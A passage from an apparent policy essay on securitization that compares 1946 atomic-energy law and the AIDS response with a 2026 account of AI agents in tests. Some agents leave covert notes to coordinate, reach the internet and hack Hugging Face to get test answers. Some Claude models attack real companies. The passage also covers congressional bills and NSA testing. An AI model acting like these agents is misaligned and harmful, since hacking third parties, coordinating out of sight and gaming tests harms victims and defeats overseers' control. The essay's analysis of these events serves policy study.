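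In April the Senate committee added a secrecy clause to McMahon's bill and gave the military a formal role alongside the commission. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves had persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose the military role. The House of Representatives then voted to put a military representative on the commission itself, but backed down in negotiations with the Senate, Time reported that summer. The House did win FBI checks on everyone with access to the secrets, and the death penalty for the worst breaches. Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

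The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five civilians in charge of almost everything nuclear. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it in quantity, and it built the bombs. The armed forces kept several ways to influence it:

- A Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives had a right to consultation on anything it considered relevant to military uses, including the control of information.
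- If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either of them could appeal to the president.
- The head of the commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces.
- The president could order the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces, or allow them to make their own.

The president's power to transfer weapons to the military turned out to matter most. The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, explains that under Truman the commission kept almost the whole stockpile, because officials feared that the military might use the weapons too early. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly every weapon. This happened with hardly any change to the custody clause, under a law that Congress had written to establish civilian control, though soldiers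 still needed the president's authority to use a weapon. A study of only the 1946 debates would miss this shift, which is roughly what the Paris School would predict.

### Restricted Data

The act also created a new category of secret called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Officials normally have to classify a document to make it secret, but the act made an entire subject secret until the commission decided otherwise. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death if a jury recommended it.

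*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes an earlier case that showed how far such a rule might reach. In the autumn of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, tried to work out the physics of the bomb from published papers and the government's own technical history. They did this partly to prove that secrecy was futile. One chapter of their book described implosion, the method behind the Nagasaki bomb, at a time when even the word was taboo among officials. A War Department official accused them of having seen secret reports, and the group's leader replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary. Groves insisted that they remove the section on bomb design, and the physicists gave in.

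They had sent in the manuscript voluntarily, and the War Department had no clear legal power over it. The new act made the legal position less certain, because many people thought "all data" included designs that private citizens had come up with on their own. William Parsons, the naval officer who had been in charge of the bomb on the flight to Hiroshima, came across the draft and feared that the commissioners themselves could be liable if they let it be published.

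Civilian control did not bring more openness. At its first meeting the commission adopted the Manhattan Project's system for deciding what to release. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, had hoped to run a liberal programme, but in Wellerstein's judgment he did almost the opposite. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* quotes McMahon telling a Detroit audience in 1949 that hiding the rate of bomb production was secrecy of a scope that had "never been attempted before during peacetime". Congress kept some oversight through a powerful joint committee, but that committee also did much of its work in secret.

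The Atomic Energy Commission made weapons, promoted nuclear power and oversaw the safety of both, so it was not a safety regulator in the modern sense. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because those jobs conflicted. The scientists won civilian control in 1946, but not the open science they had campaigned for alongside it.

### A virus before the Security Council

On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council met to discuss AIDS in Africa. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, had put the subject on the agenda and brought in Vice-President Al Gore to preside. Gore said that the Council, after more than 4,000 meetings, was discussing "a health issue as a security threat" for the first time. According to the Council's record, he also predicted that AIDS would kill about as many people in the coming decade as all the wars of the twentieth century. His prediction was much too high, since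 AIDS killed fewer than 20 million people in that decade and the two world wars alone had killed several times as many.

Besides citing the number of deaths, supporters of the security argument said that AIDS was weakening armies and police forces, killing the officials and teachers on whom weak states depended, and orphaning millions of children whom armed groups might recruit. Peacekeepers could also catch or carry the virus, as had probably happened during the UN mission in Cambodia. Some advocates were open about their tactics. *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System* (Rushton 2009) quotes the scholar Dennis Altman, who observed that a health problem belongs to one ministry, often a weak one, while a security problem goes to the top of a government's agenda.

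China and Russia refused to join the UN Security Council's discussion of AIDS and insisted that the Council was the wrong place for it, as Time reported in *Addressing Africa's Agony*. Six months later the Council nevertheless adopted Resolution 1308, which many scholars regard as the moment when AIDS became a security issue.

The resolution is much milder than its reputation. The UN Security Council (2000) stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". It did not call AIDS a threat to international peace, a finding that would have allowed sanctions or force under the UN Charter. Most of the resolution's six operative paragraphs concern peacekeepers, asking for training, prevention and voluntary, confidential testing. The resolution also emphasizes the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, where Russia and China thought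 the subject belonged. In Corry's terms, this is closer to riskification than to securitization.

Rushton therefore doubts that the securitization succeeded. He finds that the Council grew more sceptical afterwards, and that other UN bodies talked about security much less than about other aspects of AIDS. But *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, a study of China, reports that a number of security scholars think AIDS met every criterion, because leaders declared a threat, an audience accepted it, and money and policy followed. The dispute is mostly about what counts as an emergency measure. AIDS easily qualifies if new funding is enough, but less clearly if a government has to break a normal rule, because it is hard to say which rule anyone broke.

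The evidence for the threat also weakened. In *HIV/AIDS and security*, McInnes (2006) judged the Council's case "somewhat speculative" and the link between the disease and insecurity weaker than people had claimed.

### Elbe's warning and what happened to the money

Stefan Elbe treated the dispute as a question of ethics. In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), he accepted that the language of security could bring attention and resources to a neglected disease. But he warned that it would also shift the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organizations, which could override the civil liberties of people with HIV. He also warned that governments might treat their soldiers and elites first, that aid would depend on the donor's national interest instead of altruism, and that calling the disease an overwhelming threat would undo years of work against stigma.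 Elbe thought securitization theory could not settle whether the gain was worth these dangers, but people who knew about them could at least try to reduce them.

The largest test of his warning had already begun in January 2003, when President George W. Bush proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), with $15 billion over five years. Congress authorized the plan that spring and eventually provided nearly $19 billion for those years. Annual funding rose from a little over $2 billion in 2004 to about $6 billion in 2008, and the total has since passed $100 billion.

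Civilians ran almost all of the US global AIDS programme. The 2003 law put a Global AIDS Coordinator in the State Department, reporting to the secretary of state. Most of the money for work in individual countries went through the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Department of Health and Human Services, mainly its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These agencies paid hospitals, charities, universities and health ministries to test and treat people. The Defense Department got a few per cent, depending on the year and the accounting. It spent this mostly on helping foreign armed forces prevent and treat HIV among their troops, through a programme based at a naval health research centre in San Diego.

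The shift to soldiers and spies that Elbe feared mostly didn't happen in PEPFAR. His worry about priority for the armed forces fits somewhat better, since both the resolution and the Pentagon's programme were about people in uniform, but they were a small part of the total. An agency can shape a programme without paying for much of it, but PEPFAR's spending, which went mainly to clinics and drugs, still suggests that the military did not take it over.

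It is less clear that security language produced the money. In his 2003 speech Bush called the plan "a work of mercy" and appealed to the duty to help Africans. Christian groups and AIDS activists had lobbied for it, and drug prices had fallen steeply. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* says that the language of security and globalization made AIDS prominent among donors, which is plausible. But American intelligence analysts had warned in January 2000 about infectious diseases in general, and no other disease got a programme on this scale.

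### The six questions

| | Atomic energy, 1945–46 | HIV/AIDS, 2000–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke? | Truman and Groves, with many scientists arguing against them | Holbrooke and Gore |
| What was under threat? | The United States; for many scientists, the whole world | African states, their armies and UN peacekeepers |
| What was the named threat? | Soviet spies and a future foreign bomb | A virus, with no enemy behind it |
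| Who accepted the claim? | Congress accepted the danger and the secrecy, but refused Army control | The Security Council, in weak terms and with Russia and China reluctant |
| Which normal rule did the response break? | The freedom to publish science | None that is easy to name |
| Which agency gained authority? | A new civilian commission and the FBI; later the armed forces | The State Department, USAID and the health agencies |

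Congress created Restricted Data by an ordinary law after months of debate, so nobody bypassed the legislature. The law, which is still in force, protected civilian control of atomic energy but also made permanent a kind of secrecy that Americans had previously accepted only in war.

### What decided the outcome

Existing expertise only partly explains who gained power. In 1945 the Army had the factories, the files and the general who had managed the whole project, and it still lost formal control of atomic energy. But the Army's expertise depended on civilian scientists, who could leave and could tell Congress with some authority that the general was wrong. Doctors and epidemiologists already dominated the work on AIDS, and no military body could have replaced them.

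It seems to have mattered more that the experts were organized. The atomic scientists benefited from being new to lobbying and from agreeing on one simple demand. They were weaker on secrecy, because a spy scandal made their position look naive and their arguments were harder to explain.

Statutes then secured civilian control by naming a civilian body and giving it money and property. Without the 1946 act, the Army would have kept running the plants, as it did until the end of that year. Such protection is limited. A president transferred the weapons to the military under the terms of the act, and the Trump administration's dismantling of USAID in 2025 shows that a civilian agency can also lose its role without the military taking over.

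The two cases probably differ mostly because force is more useful against some threats than others. Force doesn't work against a virus, and the Pentagon had little to offer beyond its ties to other armies. An atomic bomb is itself a weapon, so the armed forces were always going to have a large role, and civilians could only limit it. Two cases aren't enough to separate the possible causes, particularly as both were slow. The ten months between the May-Johnson bill and the final act gave even a federation with one secretary time to do a lot, and three years passed between Gore's speech and PEPFAR.

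An outbreak of rogue AI agents might leave only days to decide who takes charge, and few of the other conditions that favoured civilians hold either. Private companies know the models best, and they resemble neither the Army of 1945 nor the health agencies of 2003. AI researchers are vocal and fairly well organized, but they are divided, and many would have to lobby for controls on their own employers. No American law gives a civilian commission the power over frontier models that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave one over uranium. Force has some use against software, although civilians would do much of the clean-up. In these respects, an outbreak seems closer to the atomic bomb than to HIV/AIDS.

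The 1946 experience with secrecy may apply most directly to rogue AI agents. Officials would have good reason to hide how an agent had escaped, because others could copy the method. But outside researchers might work out the method from published papers, as the Pennsylvania physicists did in their own field, and a rule covering "all data" on the subject would make the researchers' own ideas secret. The Los Alamos scientists who reviewed the physicists' draft realized that they could not specify which details to cut without confirming which ones were right. An agency that tried to censor an account of an AI escape would have the same difficulty, and it would also be withholding information from people who defend the servers an agent might attack next.

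## The 2026 break-outs by AI agents and the reaction in Washington

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in is the closest event on record to an outbreak of rogue AI agents. Anthropic and Meta soon found that their own models had entered other organizations' systems, and by early December members of Congress had written several bills in response. Most of this happened in public and within five months, so it is fairly easy to see who described the danger, whom they blamed and which agency they wanted to put in charge.

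### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its products to measure the most its models could do. It intended the test machines to have no open internet access and agents on separate tasks to work alone.

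OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal system asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied. By the end of the month, some agents had reached the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed, but the managers who later had to respond did not understand what was happening. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new place to write to one another.

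Over the next few days, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had found it. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the others' work as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

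Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. The company went public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff there to the agents, which by then had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In its disclosure of 21 July and later updates, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. In late August it added that its current monitoring system, which it had improved with hindsight from its investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

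### Anthropic and Meta

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organization, and three organizations were affected in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out.

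In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database of several hundred records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third, unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

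The number of incidents later rose to four, when Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a January case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Meta's case closely resembled the one involving a shared name. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Irregular, a contractor that helped run tests for both Meta and Anthropic, had left the internet connection open in each case and says it has fixed the problem.

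### How far this was from an outbreak

These incidents all began in tests in which people had told a model to attack something and had removed its usual safeguards, and none was an outbreak. OpenAI could end its incident by stopping its own test runs, which would not have stopped copies running on other people's servers. Anthropic's models each worked alone, stuck to the exercise they had been given and did not copy themselves. OpenAI's agents were more worrying because they divided up the work and some collected passwords and access for the group's general use, though they were still mostly trying to pass a test.

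The OpenAI case does resemble an outbreak in that the problem continued after engineers believed they had dealt with it. They cleaned up the affected system, but agents were back on the internet within days. The engineers had full authority over the machines and still missed what the agents were doing. Officials facing copies on servers in eleven countries, as in the invented case in the first section, would have much less control.

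### "Warning shot", "unprecedented" and "rogue"

Nobody could plausibly say that the break-ins had threatened anyone's survival, so people who wanted to raise the alarm had to talk about what might come next. The phrase "warning shot" suited this purpose because it implies that the first shot did little harm but a later one might kill. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, used the phrase in comments to the Associated Press within days. OpenAI adopted it five weeks later, calling the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world".

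Soares also hoped that national security officials were listening. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quote him as saying that "a lot can change when the national security community starts to notice". This comes close to openly inviting securitization. However, he wanted that community to pursue talks with China, not secrecy or emergency powers.

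OpenAI first described the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident". Calling something unprecedented often prepares listeners for unusual measures, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote that the attack deserved "an unprecedented response". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* explains that he was asking for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, and for OpenAI to publish the details. The victim of the attack was therefore using the language of exception to ask for less secrecy, and Fortune (2026) reported that other executives made the same demand.

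Some experts questioned OpenAI's motives for the disclosure. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was more publicity than an admission of fault. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and that investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". These doubts were reasonable, but the attack itself was harder to dismiss, because Hugging Face had reported it before knowing whose agents were behind it.

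The word "rogue" came mostly from journalists. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes it to OpenAI, as do several Associated Press reports, including Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. But OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July doesn't contain the word. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, which suggests overeagerness more than rebellion. Two days later, "rogue" was in a congressional press release, and by September it was in the title of a Senate hearing.

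Anthropic moved in the same direction more slowly, shifting more of the blame from the set-up of the tests to Claude. In July it described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and suggested that the models had arguably been reasonable in mistaking real systems for simulated ones. After closer study it withdrew this and concluded that the models had played down considerable evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

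### Models, companies or attackers

People who spoke about the break-outs disagreed about the source of the danger, often without noticing. Soares and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw it in the models themselves, while OpenAI's staff talked more about future attackers. At a security conference in early August, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said that fully automated attacks "are real, now" and warned that hostile groups would soon use teams of agents on purpose, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for moving too fast to do things well.

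As in the invented case, which agency should respond depends on how the threat is described. Defence and intelligence agencies would deal with attackers, while regulators, prosecutors and civil courts would deal with careless companies. If the models are the threat, somebody needs the power to shut them down or stop their development, and it is less obvious who that should be.

The White House was worried about attackers before the break-outs. In June President Trump had ordered reviews of the most powerful models before release, and his administration had already held up models from OpenAI and Anthropic over fears about hacking. After July the administration's public language stayed cooperative. It called its testing framework "voluntary", though officials declined to publish it, and at the end of September several company heads signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Neither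 phrase suggests that survival is at stake.

Members of Congress and state officials soon directed most of their criticism at careless companies. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for details of their security. Many members of the House, led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, sent questions to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Casar also asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with the heads of AI companies.

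Casar used the strongest language of this group. "This is an emergency and we need to act like it," he told a reporter. He asked for testimony, mandatory independent testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. All of these are normal business for a legislature, so his statement, though urgent, was not a securitizing move.

### Sanders's pause

Senator Bernie Sanders went further than anyone else in Congress. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to pause AI development. In September Amodei published an essay saying that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Sanders replied that "the future of humanity is at stake", and that this called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Conley 2026, *‘Hit the Brakes’*).

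The wording of Sanders's letter is macrosecuritization, with humanity as the referent object. The pause he proposed is harder to classify. Halting an industry would be drastic, but Congress could do it by statute, within ordinary politics. Progressives who welcomed Amodei's essay insisted that Congress and regulatory agencies, not the companies, should lead. Sanders's letter was not binding, and neither Congress nor the companies adopted his pause, although OpenAI had paused some of its own training.

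In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen other groups made a similar leap from extinction to regulation. They called the risks of advanced AI "plausibly existential", then asked for binding government standards, independent audits, and freedom for the states to add their own rules. Much of the letter could be about unsafe cars, because the groups complain that companies sell products that endanger users and can't be trusted to write their own rules.

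### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026). The sponsors already had a bill, and the break-in gave them a much better argument for it. They wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that an OpenAI model "went rogue", and a supporter from the Future of Life Institute called shutdown powers a "national security necessity".

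The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the main power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the department's civilian cybersecurity agency. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. Operators would have to remain able to stop such a system or cut off its users, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Serious incidents include at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown order, or a system pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

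If the secretary decided, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that such an incident had happened, he or she could order the company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress.

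Lieu defends the bill by arguing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Securitization theorists should find this attractive, because a legislature that settles the rules in advance leaves a minister less room to improvise. But the bill would also make an emergency power permanent. The secretary alone would decide whether an incident had occurred, and freedom-of-information laws would not apply to what companies submitted. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* on the conservative site Townhall, warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, since the bill requires a qualifying incident and a proportionate response, and courts could review both afterwards.

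The bill would do less about rogue agents than its name suggests. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Oddly, the sponsors' best example, the Hugging Face attack, might fall outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the bill still applies because the test stopped being structured once the agents were inside another company, and because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

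The larger gap is that the bill doesn't say who should deal with copies outside the company's control if an agent breaks out. The secretary's order would bind only the company, like the regulator's order in the invented case.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an interview on 6 August that the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch bill in 2026 (summarized in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking member of their leadership.

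### The hearing of 30 September

A Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing titled *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The subtitle sounds like the start of a securitization, but the discussion was mostly about who should pay.

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican chairing the subcommittee, said he was unsure that AI would lead to human extinction. He was worried about cyberattacks and angry with the AI companies, which were asking for an antitrust exemption so they could coordinate on safety. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse quotes his summary of their position: their product is out of control, "but we're not responsible for it". Hawley had noticed what securitization theory also predicts, that if the model is blamed, its maker starts to look like a victim, or at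 least an indispensable adviser, and can ask for favours.

The witnesses made these proposals:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, put the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack at about 1,000 and expected swarms hundreds of times larger. He wanted companies to hand incident logs to third parties and to disclose how much computing power they spend on keeping models under control.
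- Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees while a model is in development. He also wanted models to keep reasoning in a form that people can read.
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested letting victims sue under the main federal hacking law. For serious injuries and deaths he favoured strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was careless.
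- Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, explained how little outsiders can see at present. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and under a nondisclosure agreement. He added that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems.

Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos also testified. None of these five witnesses represented the armed forces or an intelligence agency, and the proposals listed here would mostly give more power to courts, auditors and outside researchers.

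Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. The act would fill a gap in the law, because the hacking offence requires somebody to break in knowingly, as Hutchins had pointed out in July, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face.

### Commerce, the intelligence director and a nuclear analogy

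The proposals that followed mostly favoured the Commerce Department. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws.

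Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles of her own on 7 October in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Six days later, she and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the administration. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they cited revelations that hundreds of incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands", might have gone undetected at OpenAI for months.

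The two senators wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's civilian AI testing unit, to lead on safety standards. (Johnson calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories would test models, alongside universities and private evaluators. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, would have a supporting role in developing AI for cyber defence. This division of labour is sensible on paper, but one of the letter's two addressees, Jay Clayton, was both director of national intelligence and the White House's "AI czar", so the senators were asking the head of the intelligence community to build up a civilian body.

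Anthropic had also been circulating a bill confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The bill was about as far from exceptional measures as a bill on catastrophic risk can get. It might be too far from them to work in a fast outbreak, because the government would have to prove its case while the agents were spreading.

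The clearest use of national security precedents came in November, in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short proposal that carries no author's name. It compares AI with nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons, and argues for treating AI the same way: "the more dangerous it is, the tighter the controls". It has three parts:

- Civilian standards bodies, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months. Loss of control is one of the hazards, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.
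- Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models, as examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants.
- AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to pass tests like those for new weapons, and contractors that hid serious risks could face penalties.

The framework is evidence that national security language doesn't have to lead to secrecy. It borrows published hazard categories and resident inspectors from the nuclear world, but includes nothing like the Restricted Data of 1946. It is less certain that anyone could borrow so selectively in practice, because the defence and intelligence agencies would help to write the levels and might well argue that some details were too dangerous to publish. The framework also doesn't specify which agency would employ the examiners, although that would decide much of the contest between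 civilian and security institutions.

In early December the bills became more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast they improve their models. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, had already brought out her own AI bill in August (Deseret News, *Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal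 safety standards.

| Proposal | Who would gain authority | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | In a House committee since July |
| Senate "duty of care" draft | Commerce secretary | Under negotiation when reported in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Courts and prosecutors | Sponsors announced plans around 1 October |
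| Cantwell-Rounds letter | CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories, with help from the NSA | A request to the White House |
| Anthropic's draft | Courts, which would have to approve a block | Never a formal bill; Anthropic promised to revise it |
| November framework | Civilian, defence and intelligence agencies jointly | A proposal without bill text |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce, through CAISI | Discussion draft |
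| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Newly introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Introduced in the summer; revised outline of 19 November |

### Into ordinary politics

In Congress, the break-outs pushed rogue AI further into ordinary politics. Members of both parties described an emergency but responded as they would to a bad accident in any industry. They wrote letters, held a hearing, argued over liability and states' rights, and drafted bills with appeals and penalties. None of the measures in the table would put the Pentagon or an intelligence agency in charge, and the emergency powers in the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act would go to civilian departments.

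The incidents probably helped, because they were small and the companies responsible were American, with executives whom officials could contact. For five days in July the public knew that an autonomous agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose it was. If OpenAI had not come forward, or if the agent had been traced to a Chinese laboratory, the attorneys general would have had nobody to write to, and the argument about future attackers would have been much stronger.

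The effect of the break-outs is also easy to overstate. Lieu's bill predated the news, and Trahan had been working on a draft AI law with the Republican Jay Obernolte since at least June. More importantly, Congress had passed none of these measures by early December, so no civilian agency had gained any legal power from them. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and the administration was in effect deciding which models could be released. Hashim and colleagues observe that Schiff's licensing scheme would largely write this practice into law. In the theory's terms, that would be desecuritization, because Congress would be taking a power that the executive had assumed on national security grounds and attaching public rules to it.

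## How the National Security Agency came to test frontier AI

Senator Schiff's bill would write into law a power over model releases that developed between April and August 2026, mostly out of public view. In the spring, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department was the federal government's main tester of frontier models. By the autumn, the director of the NSA was responsible for using classified tests to decide which models needed special scrutiny. Officials began this change before the public had heard of the break-outs. They were worried about hackers using AI, and hardly at all about AI agents acting on their own.

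### The civilian testers

CAISI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it in June 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and is not a regulator. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them before release.

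Companies took part voluntarily. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier company. CAISI was therefore never as open as some of its later defenders implied, though it published methods, guidance and several detailed reports on Chinese models.

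Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but estimates its 2026 funding at only about $15 million. Its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI also had no legal authority, so if its testers found something alarming, neither the developer nor any other part of the government had to act on it.

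### Mythos and the spring alarm

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Attackers with such a model could find flaws faster than defenders could fix them, so Anthropic held back the public release and gave a preview to about 150 organizations that work on cyber defence.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the Pentagon, the agency's parent department, had blacklisted the company in a contract dispute. The president did not give the NSA a formal role in testing until six weeks later.

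Members of Congress who oversee the intelligence agencies wanted the agencies to have this kind of access. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to see advanced models early, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He said the Commerce Department should also have a role.

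Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One (2026) reports that a US official later told a journalist at the *Economist* that Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was part of a red-teaming exercise, in which an organization attacks its own networks to find weak points.

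The two versions are compatible, since a very successful exercise would give a general alarming results to report to a senator. But they create quite different impressions, and the public had no way to choose between them. Rudd had the authority expected of a speaker in securitization theory, and he was speaking about the state's own secrets to a member of a committee that works largely in private. Still, Warner's account only became public in June, so it is poor evidence of what persuaded the White House to act.

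### The order of 2 June

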